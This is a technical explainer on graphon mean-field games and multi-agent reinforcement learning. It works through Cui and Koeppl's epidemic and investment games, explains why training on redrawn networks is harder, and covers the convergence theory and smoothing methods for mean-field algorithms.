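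The rest is due to chance. If an agent links to each other agent with probability 0.5, its neighbours make up half the population on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√N. The table shows how this variation affects the return of an agent that never takes precautions, assuming that one sixth of the population is infected throughout.

| Agents | Standard deviation of the neighbours' share | Resulting variation in the infected mass (average 0.083) | Resulting variation in return per episode (average −25) |
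|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 1.9 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

At this prevalence, an agent with an average number of neighbours does equally well with or without precautions. Agents with more neighbours should take precautions and those with fewer should not, but an agent can't tell which group it is in. With 100 agents, knowing this would reduce the average agent's loss by only about 0.75 per episode, or 3 percent.

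Cui and Koeppl ran their mean-field solution on finite networks and measured how far each agent's return was from the infinite-population prediction. The largest gap shrank as the population grew to 100, but unevenly, even though they averaged 10,000 runs at each size. They attribute the remaining oscillations to the particular networks drawn.

The gap need not shrink in a sparse network, where the average number of neighbours stays roughly constant as the population grows. If agents have five neighbours on average, the number of neighbours has a standard deviation of about 2.2, or 45 percent of the mean, whether the population is a hundred or a million. *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (Schmidt and Cui, 2026) points out that such an agent meets a small random group rather than a representative sample of the population.

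### How the draw enters the advantage estimates

If PPO's critic doesn't receive the network as input, an agent that gets a low return only because it drew unusually many neighbours will seem to have chosen bad actions.

In the epidemic game, though, redrawing the network adds only a small part of the noise. Even if the infected mass around an unprotected agent never changed, its return per episode would have a standard deviation of about 15 from the chance timing of its own infections and recoveries. With 100 agents, the network adds a standard deviation of 1.9. Since variances add, the network contributes less than 2 percent of the total variance.

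The draw does more damage when it affects every agent at once. Under uniform attachment, one third of all pairs are linked on average, but in a population of 100 this density varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Most of that variation comes from the indices, because some draws contain many well-connected agents. A denser network spreads more infection to the whole population, so averaging over the 100 agents in an episode doesn't remove the effect. Averaging over 80 networks in a batch reduces the standard deviation of the average density to about 0.003. With one network per batch, each update pushes the shared policy towards whatever suited that network.

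Cui and Koeppl's batches could have held one network or 80. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) warns that randomising training conditions, including the network's layout, can make rewards so variable that policies fail to converge. That is a plausible description of the MAPPO run if each batch held one network, but much less plausible if it held 80.

### One policy for every position

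A shared policy network has to give suitable behaviour at every index, and under uniform attachment that behaviour varies a lot with the index. An agent with an index above about 0.91 is linked to less than one twelfth of the population on average, so precautions wouldn't be worthwhile in the long run even if all its neighbours were always infected. An agent with an index near zero is linked to about half the population and often needs precautions. In the equilibrium that Cui and Koeppl computed, agents take fewer precautions at higher indices and none close to 1.

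An update based on one agent's experience also changes what the others do. Suppose the policy is simple, and the log-odds of taking precautions are a + bα, where a and b are learned. If an agent at α = 0.1 takes a precaution that turns out well, PPO raises a by some small step s and b by 0.1s. The log-odds rise by 1.01s for that agent and by 1.09s for a poorly connected agent at α = 0.9. The increase is slightly larger for the poorly connected agent, even though caution is probably a waste for it. Only data from other poorly connected agents can reverse this change.

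A neural network can learn to separate the two cases, but it needs enough data from both. This problem would also exist on a fixed network, since 100 agents would still share one policy. Redrawing may help in one respect. On a fixed network, two agents with nearly the same index can have quite different numbers of neighbours, so the best shared policy would have to change abruptly from one to the other. Over many draws these differences average out, and the best policy changes smoothly with the index.

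The order in which networks appear matters too. Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of either three or five agents to move into a formation encoded by a graph. A policy trained on one task solved it every time, but solved the other at most 1.6 percent of the time (the median of five runs). When the same policy learned one task and then the other, its success on the first fell to zero. These tasks differ more than two draws from a graphon do, because the graph tells the agents where to go, but the result shows why a stable distribution of networks isn't enough if the learner trains on one network for a long time before seeing the next. Redrawing the network every episode and mixing many episodes in each batch avoids this.

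### Four ways to make the problem easier

The simplest option is to keep one network throughout training. An agent with a fixed index can then learn from experience how exposed it is. The drawback is that the policy may be useless on other networks, although this depends on what it observes. In *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions*, Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) trained agents to contain an epidemic on a single network of 50 nodes, using a method based on MAPPO. Each agent saw its neighbours' health, precautions and number of links. On four new networks of 100 nodes, the policy eliminated the infection within 50 steps. At 1,000 nodes, it eliminated the infection on three of four networks and held it to between 10 and 15 percent on the other. That network had hubs with far more neighbours than any node in the training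 network.

Another option is to keep redrawing the network but show agents more of it. Giving each agent its number of neighbours would add one input and remove most of the uncertainty described above. A second number, the infected mass around the agent, determines its current risk exactly. Agents that saw this number could react within an episode, which should also dampen the swings between too much and too little caution. However, this would be a different game with different equilibria, because Cui and Koeppl's agents must act without this information.

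Giving the network to the critic doesn't change the game, since the critic is used only in training. But the table of links grows with the square of the population, and so does the computation in Sinha and colleagues' critic, which compares every pair of agents. The benefit would also be small here. If the critic predicts each agent's own return, accounting perfectly for the links could remove only the 2 percent of the variance that they cause.

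A graph neural network is the most general option. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing its state. In each round, it combines its neighbours' lists, for example by adding them up, and uses the result to update its own. Every node applies the same learned rules, so the policy can run on a network of any size. After k rounds, a node has information from up to k links away. Sinha and colleagues compared a policy that includes a graph neural network with an ordinary neural network trained in the same way. The ordinary one took nearly twice as long to eliminate the infection on three of the four 100-node networks, and left about 20 percent of agents infected on the fourth.

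Agents with this kind of policy must observe or exchange messages with their neighbours when they act, which Cui and Koeppl's game doesn't allow. Dense networks may also be a problem. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that passing messages between all pairs of agents can make training unstable, and in a graphon network an agent may have 50 neighbours out of 100.

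### What happens when agents train on many networks

In *Towards Generalizability of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Graphs with Recurrent Message Passing*, Weil, Bao and colleagues (2024) trained agents on both fixed and redrawn networks. The agents are 20 data packets, each finding its way through a network of 20 nodes, and all learn at once with a shared Q-learning network. In one version of the task, links have unlimited capacity, so one packet's route doesn't affect another's reward. In the other, links can fill up and packets block one another.

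This makes the experiment more informative than intended, because when capacity is unlimited, what the other packets learn can't change which route is best. The table gives packets delivered per step as a percentage of what a shortest-path rule delivers on the same networks.

| Training | Unlimited capacity | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed network (four tried separately) | 100% | 93–109% |
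| Redrawn networks, tested on 1,000 others | 88% | 93% |
| The same, with packets barred from revisiting nodes | 99% | 105% |

Only the first column measures distance from the best possible result, because shortest paths are no longer optimal when links fill up. In that column, redrawing the networks led to a 12 percent loss, even though non-stationarity played no part. Much of the loss came from packets travelling in loops, and a rule against revisiting nodes recovered nearly all of it.

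The choice of graph neural network made a much bigger difference. With unlimited capacity, the best one delivered 3.12 packets per step, while a standard design called GraphSAGE delivered 0.04. GraphSAGE could represent the relevant information, since it had predicted path lengths fairly well in a separate test, and Weil and colleagues couldn't explain its failure. The result shows that training on redrawn networks can collapse even when no agent's learning disturbs another's. A failed run on redrawn networks is therefore weak evidence that the agents failed because the others kept changing their behavior.

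The rows can be compared only roughly, because the agents on redrawn networks trained for ten times as many steps, in shorter episodes and with extra inputs from the graph neural network. Every node had three links, so the experiment did not test the effect of hubs.

Simultaneous learning on varying networks can work at much larger scales. Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained cooperative agents on randomly sampled networks, some with several thousand nodes. They kept the policy's design fixed and changed only the critic. In a firefighting task, where lower scores are better, the average fire level was 2.98 with a critic that predicted the whole team's reward and 3.01 with no critic at all. It fell to 2.64 with a critic that gave each agent credit mainly for rewards nearby in the network. Rashwan and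 colleagues conclude that a global critic gives a weak or noisy signal in large systems. But the tasks are cooperative, so these results don't show that selfish agents would reach an equilibrium.

### A test that would separate the causes

Four training runs on the epidemic game would help considerably in measuring how much difficulty redrawing the network adds. There would be one run for each combination of a fixed or redrawn network with frozen or still-learning opponents, all with the same population, graphon and PPO settings.

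| Runs that settle on a good policy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the two with frozen opponents | Other agents' learning, or best responses that cycle |
| Only the two with a fixed network | Variation between networks |
| All except redrawn network with learning opponents | The two difficulties together |
| None | Noisy gradients or unsuitable settings |

The frozen agents should be set to "never protect", where the learner's best response is clear and worth about 22 per episode. If they played the equilibrium, the learner would be nearly indifferent between its actions, and its policy could drift without losing reward. The learner should also get as much data as the shared policy gets from 100 agents, or having less data would itself make the runs with frozen opponents noisier. Because fixing the network lets agents learn how many neighbours they have, a fifth run should redraw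 the network but show them that number. If this run settled and the ordinary redrawn one didn't, not knowing that number would be the likely cause of the failure to settle.

No published study appears to have run all four combinations on one game. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) covers one of them. It trains a single learner on one random network against an attacker that follows fixed rules, then tests it on 50 new networks. *DecArena* (2026) trains policies on networks of 10 and 50 nodes, then tests them on larger networks and on a different type of network. Both studies measure how well a finished policy transfers, not whether training converges.

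For the epidemic game with 100 agents, the calculations above suggest that redrawing the network would add little difficulty as long as each batch contains many networks. If each batch contained only one, redrawing could account for much of the difficulty.

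## How do mean-field and graphon methods replace the many learners?

Cui and Koeppl's own method computes a policy for infinitely many agents and then gives it to the agents in the finite game, who do no learning themselves. Training uses the graphon in place of the randomly drawn network.

### Freezing the population

In the epidemic game, one agent can change the infected mass around another by at most 1/N. With infinitely many agents this influence vanishes, so an agent choosing a policy can take the mean field at all 50 steps as given. Finding its best response is then an ordinary single-agent problem. A mean-field method alternates between solving that problem and updating the mean field:

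1. Choose a starting mean field for every time step, such as the one that results when everyone acts at random.
2. Hold it fixed and find the best response of one representative agent.
3. Work out the mean field that would result if the whole population used that policy.
4. Return to step 2 with the new mean field.

If step 3 gives back the mean field that went into step 2, the policy and the mean field form a mean-field equilibrium. This means that the policy is a best response to the mean field that results when everyone follows that policy.

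The population's behavior stays fixed while the representative agent learns in step 2, so the convergence proofs for single-agent learning apply as long as the agent observes the time. The target changes only between rounds, so the agent doesn't train on data from a population that no longer exists. This removes the non-stationarity within each round but does not guarantee that the rounds converge.

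Cui and Koeppl credit the mean-field idea to Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) and to Lasry and Lions (2007), who developed it independently for games in continuous time. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, list its assumptions: agents are interchangeable, no single agent has much influence on the others, and the population is large enough for its random fluctuations to average out. In the epidemic game, the weight of 1/N on each link satisfies the second assumption. The first fails on most networks because well-connected and poorly connected agents are not interchangeable, and the graphon solves this problem.

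The computation also no longer depends on the number of agents. As Garrido-Merchán points out, the method trains one policy instead of N, and the mean field it stores is only as large as one agent's set of states. For the epidemic game without a network, the mean field is a single number per time step, the share of agents who are infected.

### Selfish agents, a planner and an average action

The procedure above solves a mean-field game, in which each agent pursues its own reward. Mean-field control also assumes an infinite population, but a single planner chooses everyone's policy to maximise the average reward. Garrido-Merchán shows the difference with two roads. A driver's reward is −m on the first road, where m is the share of drivers using it, and always −1 on the second. The first road gives a higher reward until everyone is on it, so at equilibrium all drivers use it and receive −1.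 A planner would send half of them down each road, for an average reward of −0.75.

The gap is wider in the simplified epidemic game, with an Erdős–Rényi density of 0.5 and one constant rate of precautions. At the equilibrium rate of 40 percent, the average agent loses 0.5 per step in the long run. A planner choosing among constant rates would pick 50 percent, which is just enough for the infection to die out, and the loss would fall to 0.25. Selfish agents can't sustain this rate because, once infection is rare, each of them does better by dropping its precautions.

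A planner can't treat the mean field as fixed, because its choice of policy changes the whole population's behaviour. In the planner's problem, the state is therefore the population's distribution and the action is a policy for everyone. *Graphon Mean-Field Control for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sets up this problem for agents on a network and solves it with single-agent PPO. The state is much bigger than in a mean-field game. Dividing the epidemic game's agents into 100 groups by graphon index, for example, would make the state 100 continuous numbers, one infected share for each group. But the planner faces a single optimisation problem in which nobody else adapts, so best responses cannot cycle.

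A third method has a similar name but keeps the finite population. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that an agent's action values depend on what every other agent does. With 100 agents and two actions each, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. They replace the neighbours' separate actions with a mean action, the share of neighbours taking each action:

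Q_j(s, a_1, …, a_N) ≈ Q_j(s, a_j, ā_j)

Here a_j is agent j's own action and ā_j is the mean action of its neighbours. An agent with 99 neighbours now has only 200 combinations to consider in each state. To justify using the mean action, Yang and colleagues write the value as an average over pairs of the agent and one neighbour, then expand each pair's value around the mean action. The first-order errors cancel exactly because the neighbours' deviations from their mean add to zero. The remaining second-order error is bounded if the values change smoothly, and Yang and colleagues argue that it tends to cancel when neighbours are alike.

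All N agents still learn at once, so the mean action summarises the behaviour of opponents whose policies keep changing. Conditioning value estimates on it still removes some of the instability. In a toy example by Yang and colleagues, nine agents on a grid choose between up and down, and each earns between −2 and 2 depending on how many of its four neighbours made the same choice. The value of choosing down when all four neighbours choose down is 2, however the neighbours' policies change. Conditioning a centralised critic on everyone's actions gives the same protection but takes much more computation. In a game with later steps, an action's value also depends on what the neighbours will do next, which still changes as they learn.

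Yang and colleagues prove that their method converges to a Nash equilibrium, but only under restrictive assumptions. At every point in training, the action values define a one-step game in each state, and each of these games must have an equilibrium that is either the best outcome for all agents or a saddle point, where an agent loses by deviating and gains when the others deviate. They acknowledge that this is a strong constraint, but found that learning converged in practice without it. Garrido-Merchán classes the method as a modelling choice rather than a limit theorem, because it is not derived from an infinite population.

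The method doesn't suit the epidemic game well. A healthy agent's risk depends on how many of its neighbours are infected, not on how many are taking precautions at that moment. The mean action is also an average per neighbour, so it doesn't show whether an agent has one neighbour or fifty. Agents would also have to observe the mean action, which Cui and Koeppl's rules don't allow.

| | Who learns | What the others do meanwhile | What counts as a solution |
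|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | N agents | Learn too | Depends on whose return the critic predicts |
| Mean-action method | N agents | Learn too, with their actions averaged | Nash equilibrium of the finite game |
| Mean-field game | One representative agent | Follow a frozen mean field | A policy and mean field that reproduce each other |
| Mean-field control | One planner | Follow the planner's policy | The highest average reward |

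### Putting the network back

A single mean field can't describe a network in which some agents are much better connected than others. The graphon version gives each graphon index its own. Infinitely many agents fill the interval from 0 to 1, and μ_t^β is the distribution of states at time t for an agent with index β. In the epidemic game, this is simply the probability that the agent is infected. The neighbourhood mean field of an agent with index α is

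G_t^α = ∫ W(α, β) · μ_t^β dβ

with β running from 0 to 1. Compared with the finite game, the integral replaces each link by its probability and each neighbour's state by its distribution. Both kinds of chance average out, so G_t^α is not random. For example, if half the agents at every index are infected, the infected mass under uniform attachment is (1 − α²)/4. That is 0.25 for the best-connected agent and zero for the agent at α = 1.

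An equilibrium now consists of a policy and a sequence of state distributions for each index. Each policy must be a best response to the neighbourhood mean field at its index, and the policies together must produce those state distributions.

On an Erdős–Rényi graphon, every agent faces p times the same population distribution, so all agents have the same problem. Caines and Huang developed an earlier version in continuous time. In *Graphon Mean Field Games and the GMFG Equations*, they note that setting the graphon to 1 everywhere gives the ordinary mean-field game. Setting it to 0 removes all interaction between agents. Their model places a cluster of agents at each point of the network, and both the number of clusters and the size of the smallest one must grow without limit. Cui and Koeppl need only one agent per point, which matches the epidemic game.

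A graphon game has infinitely many kinds of agent, but Cui and Koeppl turn it into an ordinary mean-field game with a larger state by making the index part of the state. An agent's state becomes the pair (x, α), where x is its health and α is its index, which takes a random value between 0 and 1 at the start of the episode and then never changes. Agents now differ only in their state, just as healthy and infected agents do, so they are interchangeable again. The theory of ordinary mean-field games therefore applies, as does any algorithm for them, and one policy with α as an input covers the entire population. Hu and colleagues use the same method for the planner's problem.

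### Solving the game with index classes

Cui and Koeppl's first algorithm divides the indices into classes and computes everything exactly from the rules of the game. It uses 101 evenly spaced indices from 0 to 1 and assigns every other index the policy of the nearest one. Each class represents about 1 percent of an infinite population, not a single agent.

The algorithm starts from the mean field that results when all agents choose each action with equal probability. Each round then has a backward half and a forward half.

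The backward half finds each class's best response by working back from the end of the episode. After the last step, all values are zero. At each earlier step, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the best action at the next step, with the neighbourhood mean field held fixed. The epidemic game has 101 classes, 50 steps, two states and two actions, so each round computes about 20,000 values. The policy is a softmax over these values, or the best action if the temperature is zero.

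The forward half starts every class at the initial distribution and applies the new policies one step at a time. At each step it computes each class's neighbourhood mean field as a weighted sum over all classes, then uses that mean field to find the class's distribution at the next step. The next round uses the resulting mean fields. Training ran for 250 rounds on the epidemic game and 50 on the investment game, and took about 24 hours on a single processor core.

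We can work through one round by hand with just two classes. Suppose half the population has index 0.25 and half has index 0.75, under uniform attachment. The link density is 0.75 within the first class and 0.25 both within the second and between the two. Half of each class starts infected, and every healthy agent takes precautions with probability 0.5.

| | Index 0.25 | Index 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
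| Infected share at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Infected mass around each agent | ½(0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.25 | ½(0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.125 |
| Risk without precautions | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 |
| Still infected after one step | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Newly infected | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 |
| Infected share after one step | 0.45 | 0.425 |

Repeating this step gives the mean field for the whole episode. The infected mass falls throughout because precautions at a rate of one half are enough for the infection to slowly die out. By step 10, it drops from 0.25 to about 0.10 in the better-connected class and from 0.125 to about 0.05 in the other.

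Now freeze these numbers and find the best responses. Let D_t be how much better off an agent is healthy than infected at step t, and let g_t be the infected mass around it. A healthy agent should take precautions at step t if their cost, 0.5, is less than the expected damage from going without, 0.8 · g_t · D_{t+1}. Working backwards from D = 0 after the last step,

D_t = 2 + 0.8 · D_{t+1} − min(0.5, 0.8 · g_t · D_{t+1})

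The first two terms are an infected agent's immediate loss and its expected future loss from staying ill. The last term is a healthy agent's loss from either protecting itself or going unprotected, whichever is smaller. With the mean fields held fixed, the better-connected class should protect itself for the first 15 steps and the other class for only the first five.

A softmax policy replaces these cut-offs with gradual changes in probability. Cui and Koeppl used a temperature of 0.101 for this graphon. At that temperature, the better-connected class almost always takes precautions at step 0, when doing so gains it about 1. At the fifth step, the other class gains less than 0.01 from precautions and takes them with a probability of about 52 percent.

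If everyone follows the exact best responses, infection falls to about 2 percent in one class and 8 percent in the other by step 15, then climbs again because nobody is protecting themselves. The second round therefore starts from a very different mean field, so the algorithm may need many rounds and can fail to converge.

Using two classes also overstates the share of the population an agent is linked to by about 0.03, because all agents in a class count as equally connected. With 100 classes placed in the same way, this error is about 0.00001. In practice, far fewer than 100 seem to be enough, since Cui and Koeppl found much the same solution to the epidemic game under uniform attachment with 10, 30 and 50 classes.

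### Training PPO against a frozen population

Backward induction requires a list of every state and action, which isn't possible if, say, states are continuous. Cui and Koeppl's second algorithm therefore keeps the same loop but estimates both halves from samples.

In the first half, PPO trains one agent against the frozen mean field. The agent receives a random index at the start of each episode, and its policy network takes the agent's state, index and the time as input. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units, and the other settings are the ones the MAPPO run borrowed.

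The second half estimates the new mean field by simulation. It creates 200 particles, each with a random index and a starting state, and runs them through an episode under the new policy. It does this five times and averages the results:

G_t^α ≈ (1/5) Σ_k (1/200) Σ_m W(α, α_m) · [state of particle m in run k at time t]

The particles resemble a finite population, but unlike the agents in the MAPPO run, they all follow a fixed policy instead of learning, and they interact without a sampled network. The algorithm instead weights each pair's interaction by the link probability. The estimate is still noisy. With 1,000 particles in total and one sixth of them infected, the infected mass on an Erdős–Rényi network with p = 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.006 around a true value of 0.083.

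Both algorithms use more information than MAPPO, which needs only the ability to run the finite game. The index-class method needs the rules of the game and the graphon in explicit form. PPO needs a simulator that can place one agent in any population the researcher specifies. Besides keeping the opponents' behavior fixed, the graphon method therefore removes the noise from randomly drawn networks and, in the index-class version, all sampling noise.

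### What the theorems guarantee

Cui and Koeppl's theorems assume that rewards, transition probabilities and the graphon are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs. Both of their games and all three graphons satisfy this. In their first theorem, they prove that the graphon game then has an equilibrium. Once the index is part of the state, this follows from Saldi, Başar and Raginsky's existence theorem for ordinary mean-field games. The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique. Caines and Huang prove uniqueness in their continuous-time version, but only if policies and mean fields respond weakly enough to each other.

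An equilibrium of the infinite game is useful only if it can be used to draw conclusions about a finite one, and the reformulation does not establish that connection. Theorems for ordinary mean-field games compare the infinite population with a finite one in which every pair interacts with weight W(α, β), but in the actual game two agents either have a link or don't. Cui and Koeppl therefore had to prove separately that random links average out.

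They show that if all agents in a growing population use the policies from the infinite game, the distribution of states across the population approaches the mean field, even if one agent deviates. This requires the policies to change smoothly across indices, except for a finite number of jumps. If the networks converge to the graphon at a rate of 1/√N, the error in the distribution shrinks at the same rate, so a population four times as large has about half the error. W-random graphs from the three graphons should meet this condition, since random links and unevenly spaced indices both cause errors of roughly that size.

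A third theorem uses this to bound how much an agent can gain by deviating from the equilibrium policy. Suppose an agent's return in the finite game is within 1 of its return in the infinite game, both when it follows the equilibrium policy and when it deviates in any way. Since no deviation brings a gain in the infinite game, none can bring a gain of more than 2 in the finite game. Therefore, for any ε and p above zero, once the population is large enough, at most a fraction p of agents can gain more than ε by deviating.

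The theorem does not specify how large that is. The 1/√N rate applies to the distribution of states, and Cui and Koeppl give no rate for the possible gain. Garrido-Merchán cites a proof that the possible gain shrinks like 1/√N in mean-field games without a network. That factor is 0.32 for ten agents, 0.1 for a hundred and 0.01 for ten thousand, but it multiplies a constant that depends on the game. If the constant were 100, which is what an agent in the epidemic game loses by being infected for a whole episode, the bound would be 1 for ten thousand agents and 10 for a hundred, which is too loose to be of much use. Carmona and Laurière add that the rate depends on what one measures. The average of a fixed quantity across independent agents has an error of order 1/√N, but some distances between whole distributions shrink more slowly when an agent's state has many dimensions.

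With enough classes and a large enough population, the class algorithm's exact solution is also an approximate equilibrium of the finite game. With softmax policies, the algorithm converges if the temperature is high enough. Cui and Koeppl don't prove comparable guarantees for the PPO version and leave that to future work.

In the cooperative version, Hu and colleagues show that the planner's best average reward differs between the infinite and finite populations by order 1/√N, again if the networks converge at that rate. Their guarantee for a planner who works with classes requires a low discount rate, the weight that each step gives to the next. Under the epidemic game's transition rules, the rate would have to be below about 0.38, so rewards three steps ahead would count for only about 5 percent as much as immediate ones, whereas Cui and Koeppl's game gives all 50 steps full weight.

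### What the experiments measured

In the solutions to the epidemic game under uniform and ranked attachment, better-connected agents took more precautions but were still infected more often, so their caution only partly made up for their exposure. In the investment game, firms invested up to a certain quality and then stopped. Well-connected firms stopped earlier because they competed with more products. These patterns are plausible, which is some evidence that the algorithms found sensible solutions.

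PPO's solution to the investment game resembled the one from index classes, and this agreement between two quite different algorithms is stronger evidence for the solution than its low exploitability relative to the random policy. PPO's exploitability was about 2 and the random policy's was 30 or more, but the random policy is a weak baseline. It spends about 50 per episode on investment, even though by about step 20 it has typically reached a quality of 6, after which an investment succeeds at most 30 percent of the time.

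Cui and Koeppl measured both exploitabilities in the infinite game. This tests whether the algorithm solved that game, but not how well the infinite game approximates the finite one.

In a separate experiment, Cui and Koeppl compared agents' returns on finite networks with the predicted returns. For each graphon, they drew five sequences of W-random graphs and gave every agent the equilibrium policy for its index. The largest gap between an agent's return and the prediction shrank unevenly as the population grew to 100. This measure is stricter than the theorem, which allows a small share of agents to be exceptions.

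But every agent in this experiment followed the equilibrium policy, and the theorem about incentives requires the prediction to hold for agents that deviate as well. The results show that the infinite game predicts returns increasingly well, but not how much an agent could gain by switching to another policy. Cui and Koeppl never measured exploitability in the finite game, which would show how close their method and MAPPO each came to an equilibrium there.

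In the epidemic game on a fixed Erdős–Rényi network of 100 agents, an agent that adapted its precautions to its actual number of neighbours would gain the 0.75 per episode estimated earlier. The exploitability of the mean-field solution there is therefore probably not much below 0.75, and it could be higher if agents can gain in other ways. To look for larger gains, one could freeze 99 agents at the equilibrium policy and train the last one with single-agent PPO.

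## Do mean-field methods themselves always converge?

Mean-field methods freeze the population during each round, so the representative agent faces a stationary problem. The next round starts from a new mean field, and the agent's best response to it may be completely different. Under MAPPO, the other agents' policies change while each agent learns. A mean-field method moves this non-stationarity from the inner learning problem to the outer loop, which converges only if the changes between rounds shrink to zero.

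### When the loop is certain to converge

Each round applies two maps, one from a mean field to a policy and one from that policy to the mean field it produces. Suppose that any change in the mean field changes the policy by at most c₁ times as much, and any change in the policy changes the resulting mean field by at most c₂ times as much. A full round then multiplies the distance between two mean fields by at most c₁c₂. If this product is below 1, the loop is a contraction, which has exactly one equilibrium and always converges to it. With a product of 0.5, for example, the distance to equilibrium at least halves every round, and less than a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds.

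Cui and Koeppl give this condition in their graphon paper and say that it is "not assured". Their earlier paper, *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), explains why. It proves that a game with finitely many states and actions never meets the condition if agents choose exact, deterministic best responses, except in trivial games where the loop returns the same mean field whatever it starts from.

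The proof uses the fact that there are only finitely many deterministic policies. As the mean field changes gradually, the best response stays the same until it switches to a different policy. Two mean fields on either side of a switch can be arbitrarily close, but their best responses are a fixed distance apart, so no finite c₁ exists.

In their simplest example, a large population chooses between left and right, and each agent's penalty is the share of the population that made the same choice. If 51 percent go left, everyone's best response is to go right. Once everyone has gone right, the best response is to go left, and the population alternates forever. The only equilibrium is an even split, which no deterministic policy produces.

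A loop that is not a contraction can still converge. With finitely many deterministic policies and a fixed rule for breaking ties, the loop must eventually repeat a policy. It then either stays at that policy, which is an exact equilibrium, or cycles forever. The left–right game cycles, while the investment game converged without smoothing on two of the three graphons.

### Why the epidemic loop oscillates

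The simplified calculation showed that the epidemic game has the same kind of feedback as the left–right game. In Cui and Koeppl's earlier paper, the exact loop was still cycling after 10,000 rounds on a version of the epidemic game without a network.

The 50-step game is more stable than the simplified one in one respect, because half the agents start every episode infected, whatever the policy. If agents' choices depended only on current infection, the first round would get step 0 right, the second would get step 1 right, and the whole episode would settle within 50 rounds. But choices also depend on later infection, because staying healthy now is worth less to an agent that will probably fall ill soon anyway.

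In a very large Erdős–Rényi network with p = 0.5, precautions are worthwhile at steps 0 to 4, whatever agents expect later. By step 5 the infected mass around an agent has fallen to 0.082, and precautions are worthwhile only if being healthy rather than infected at step 6 is worth more than 7.63. That value can lie anywhere between 7.5 and 10, depending on later infection. All agents make the same calculation, so they all switch together. Prevalence at step 6 is 13 percent if they protect themselves at step 5 and 19 percent if they do not. This difference changes the best responses at later steps, which can change whether precautions are worthwhile at step 5.

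### Smoothing the best response

A softmax policy removes the jumps. It assigns each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/η), where Q is the action's value and η the temperature. Small changes in the values then cause only small changes in the probabilities, with a Lipschitz constant proportional to 1/η. The bound for the whole loop becomes c₁c₂/η, where c₁ now measures how strongly the action values respond to the mean field. A high enough temperature brings this bound below 1, and Cui and Koeppl use this argument to prove that their index-class algorithm converges.

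It converges to a smoothed equilibrium, in which agents still choose worse actions some of the time. Lowering the temperature brings this closer to a Nash equilibrium but weakens the guarantee of convergence. In the left–right game, the guarantee is stricter than necessary. Cui and Koeppl calculate that any temperature above 1 is sufficient and observe convergence from 0.7, while a direct calculation puts the true threshold at 0.5. Smoothing does not change the equilibrium in this game, which is an even split at every temperature.

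Cui and Koeppl looked for the lowest temperature that gave both convergence and low exploitability in the graphon games. They plotted the mean, minimum and maximum exploitability over the last ten rounds at many temperatures. A gap between the minimum and maximum meant that the loop was still fluctuating.

| Graphon | Temperature, epidemic game | Temperature, investment game |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attachment | 0.101 | 0 |
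| Ranked attachment | 0.3 | 0 |
| Erdős–Rényi, p = 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.05 |

The temperature is highest for the epidemic on the densest graphon, which fits the earlier calculation that denser populations react more sharply to a change in precautions. In the investment game, only the Erdős–Rényi graphon needed smoothing, possibly because all firms there face the same problem and switch together, whereas on the other graphons firms with different indices switch at different points.

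The theorem does not explain why temperatures this low worked. For the epidemic on the Erdős–Rényi graphon, a rough calculation suggests that the theorem requires a temperature of at least 3, about thirty times the one used. At a temperature of 3, an infected agent would take precautions 46 percent of the time, even though they do not help it and reduce its reward by 0.5. At 0.3 it would do so 16 percent of the time, and at 0.101 less than 1 percent. The chosen temperatures are low enough to give sensible behaviour, but the evidence that the loop converges at them is experimental.

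In their earlier paper, Cui and Koeppl found no temperature above zero at which the algorithm both converged and performed well in a taxi game. The game has too many states for exact calculation, so they estimated action values with a neural network. The policy swung between two modes. Most states call for one particular action, so a nearly random policy does very badly, with an exploitability of about 35.

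They also tried pulling policies towards a reference policy, called the prior, which need not be random. The probability of an action is then proportional to q · exp(Q/η), where q is its probability under the prior, so a high temperature keeps agents close to the prior. After every 100 rounds they made the latest policy the new prior and raised the temperature slightly. On the epidemic game without a network, this reduced exploitability to about 0.068, compared with 0.281 for the best result with a uniform prior. With a constant temperature, the procedure had still not converged after 1,000 rounds.

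### Averaging, small steps and monotonicity

Fictitious play still uses the exact best response, but to the average of past rounds. Suppose the left–right game starts with 60 percent of agents on the left. Everyone's best response is to go right, which brings the average share on the left to 30 percent. Everyone then prefers left, and the average rises to 53 percent. The next averages are 40, 52, 43 and 51 percent. The best response keeps switching sides, but each new round carries less weight, so the average approaches an even split.

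In Cui and Koeppl's earlier paper, averaging both policies and mean fields found the equilibrium only in the left–right game. Averaging only the policies also solved rock–paper–scissors but failed on the epidemic game, though fictitious play did better when combined with softmax policies. Averaging policies is computationally demanding with neural networks, because the algorithm has to keep its past policies.

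Online mirror descent changes the policy gradually instead. In each round, it multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of the step size times the action's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a step size of 0.1, an action whose value is 1 higher than that of its only alternative goes from a probability of 50 percent to 52.5 percent after one round, and to 73 percent after ten if the gap stays the same. Unlike a softmax with a fixed temperature, mirror descent lets small advantages accumulate, so the policy can end up close to deterministic.

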